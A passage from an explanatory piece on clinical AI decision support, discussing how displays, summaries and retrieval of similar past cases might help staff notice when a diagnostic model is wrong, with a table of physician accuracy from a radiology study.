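For the patient whose blood sample sat too long before analysis, the display could show when staff took the sample and when the laboratory analysed it. For the patient on a beta-blocker, a note that the model does not account for drugs would prompt staff to consider the drug's effect. But the note would be the same for every patient, so staff might soon stop reading it.

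Another approach is to organise the patient's information into a summary without recommending anything. Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, expected such summaries to be fairly objective. But one surgical resident pointed out that a summary could emphasise the wrong piece of information. A summary that leaves out the beta-blocker could mislead a doctor in much the same way as a falsely low score.

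Showing similar past cases is closer to a tested method. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared a heatmap with a display that retrieves past images matching the AI's diagnosis, so that the physician can compare them with the patient's own. The physicians' accuracy was:

| | No AI | AI diagnosis alone | With heatmap | With past images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
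| AI right | 45% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| AI wrong | 24% | 27% | 25% | 27% |

The past images may have helped slightly when the AI was right, but they made no difference when it was wrong. Each figure for wrong diagnoses has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. On the images that the AI got wrong, physicians working without AI were right only 24% of the time. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians working without AI were also less accurate where the model was wrong (62%) than where it was right (76%). Even a perfect warning would therefore often leave the decision to a clinician who also finds the case difficult.

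In those cases, a warning needs to lead to a new examination, another test or a call to a senior colleague. Accuracy figures for similar patients, like those Walraven and colleagues propose, could help staff decide when to do this. If a model is wrong for 40% of transplant patients, staff cannot tell from that figure which patients those are, but they have a good reason to examine every transplant patient before relying on the score.
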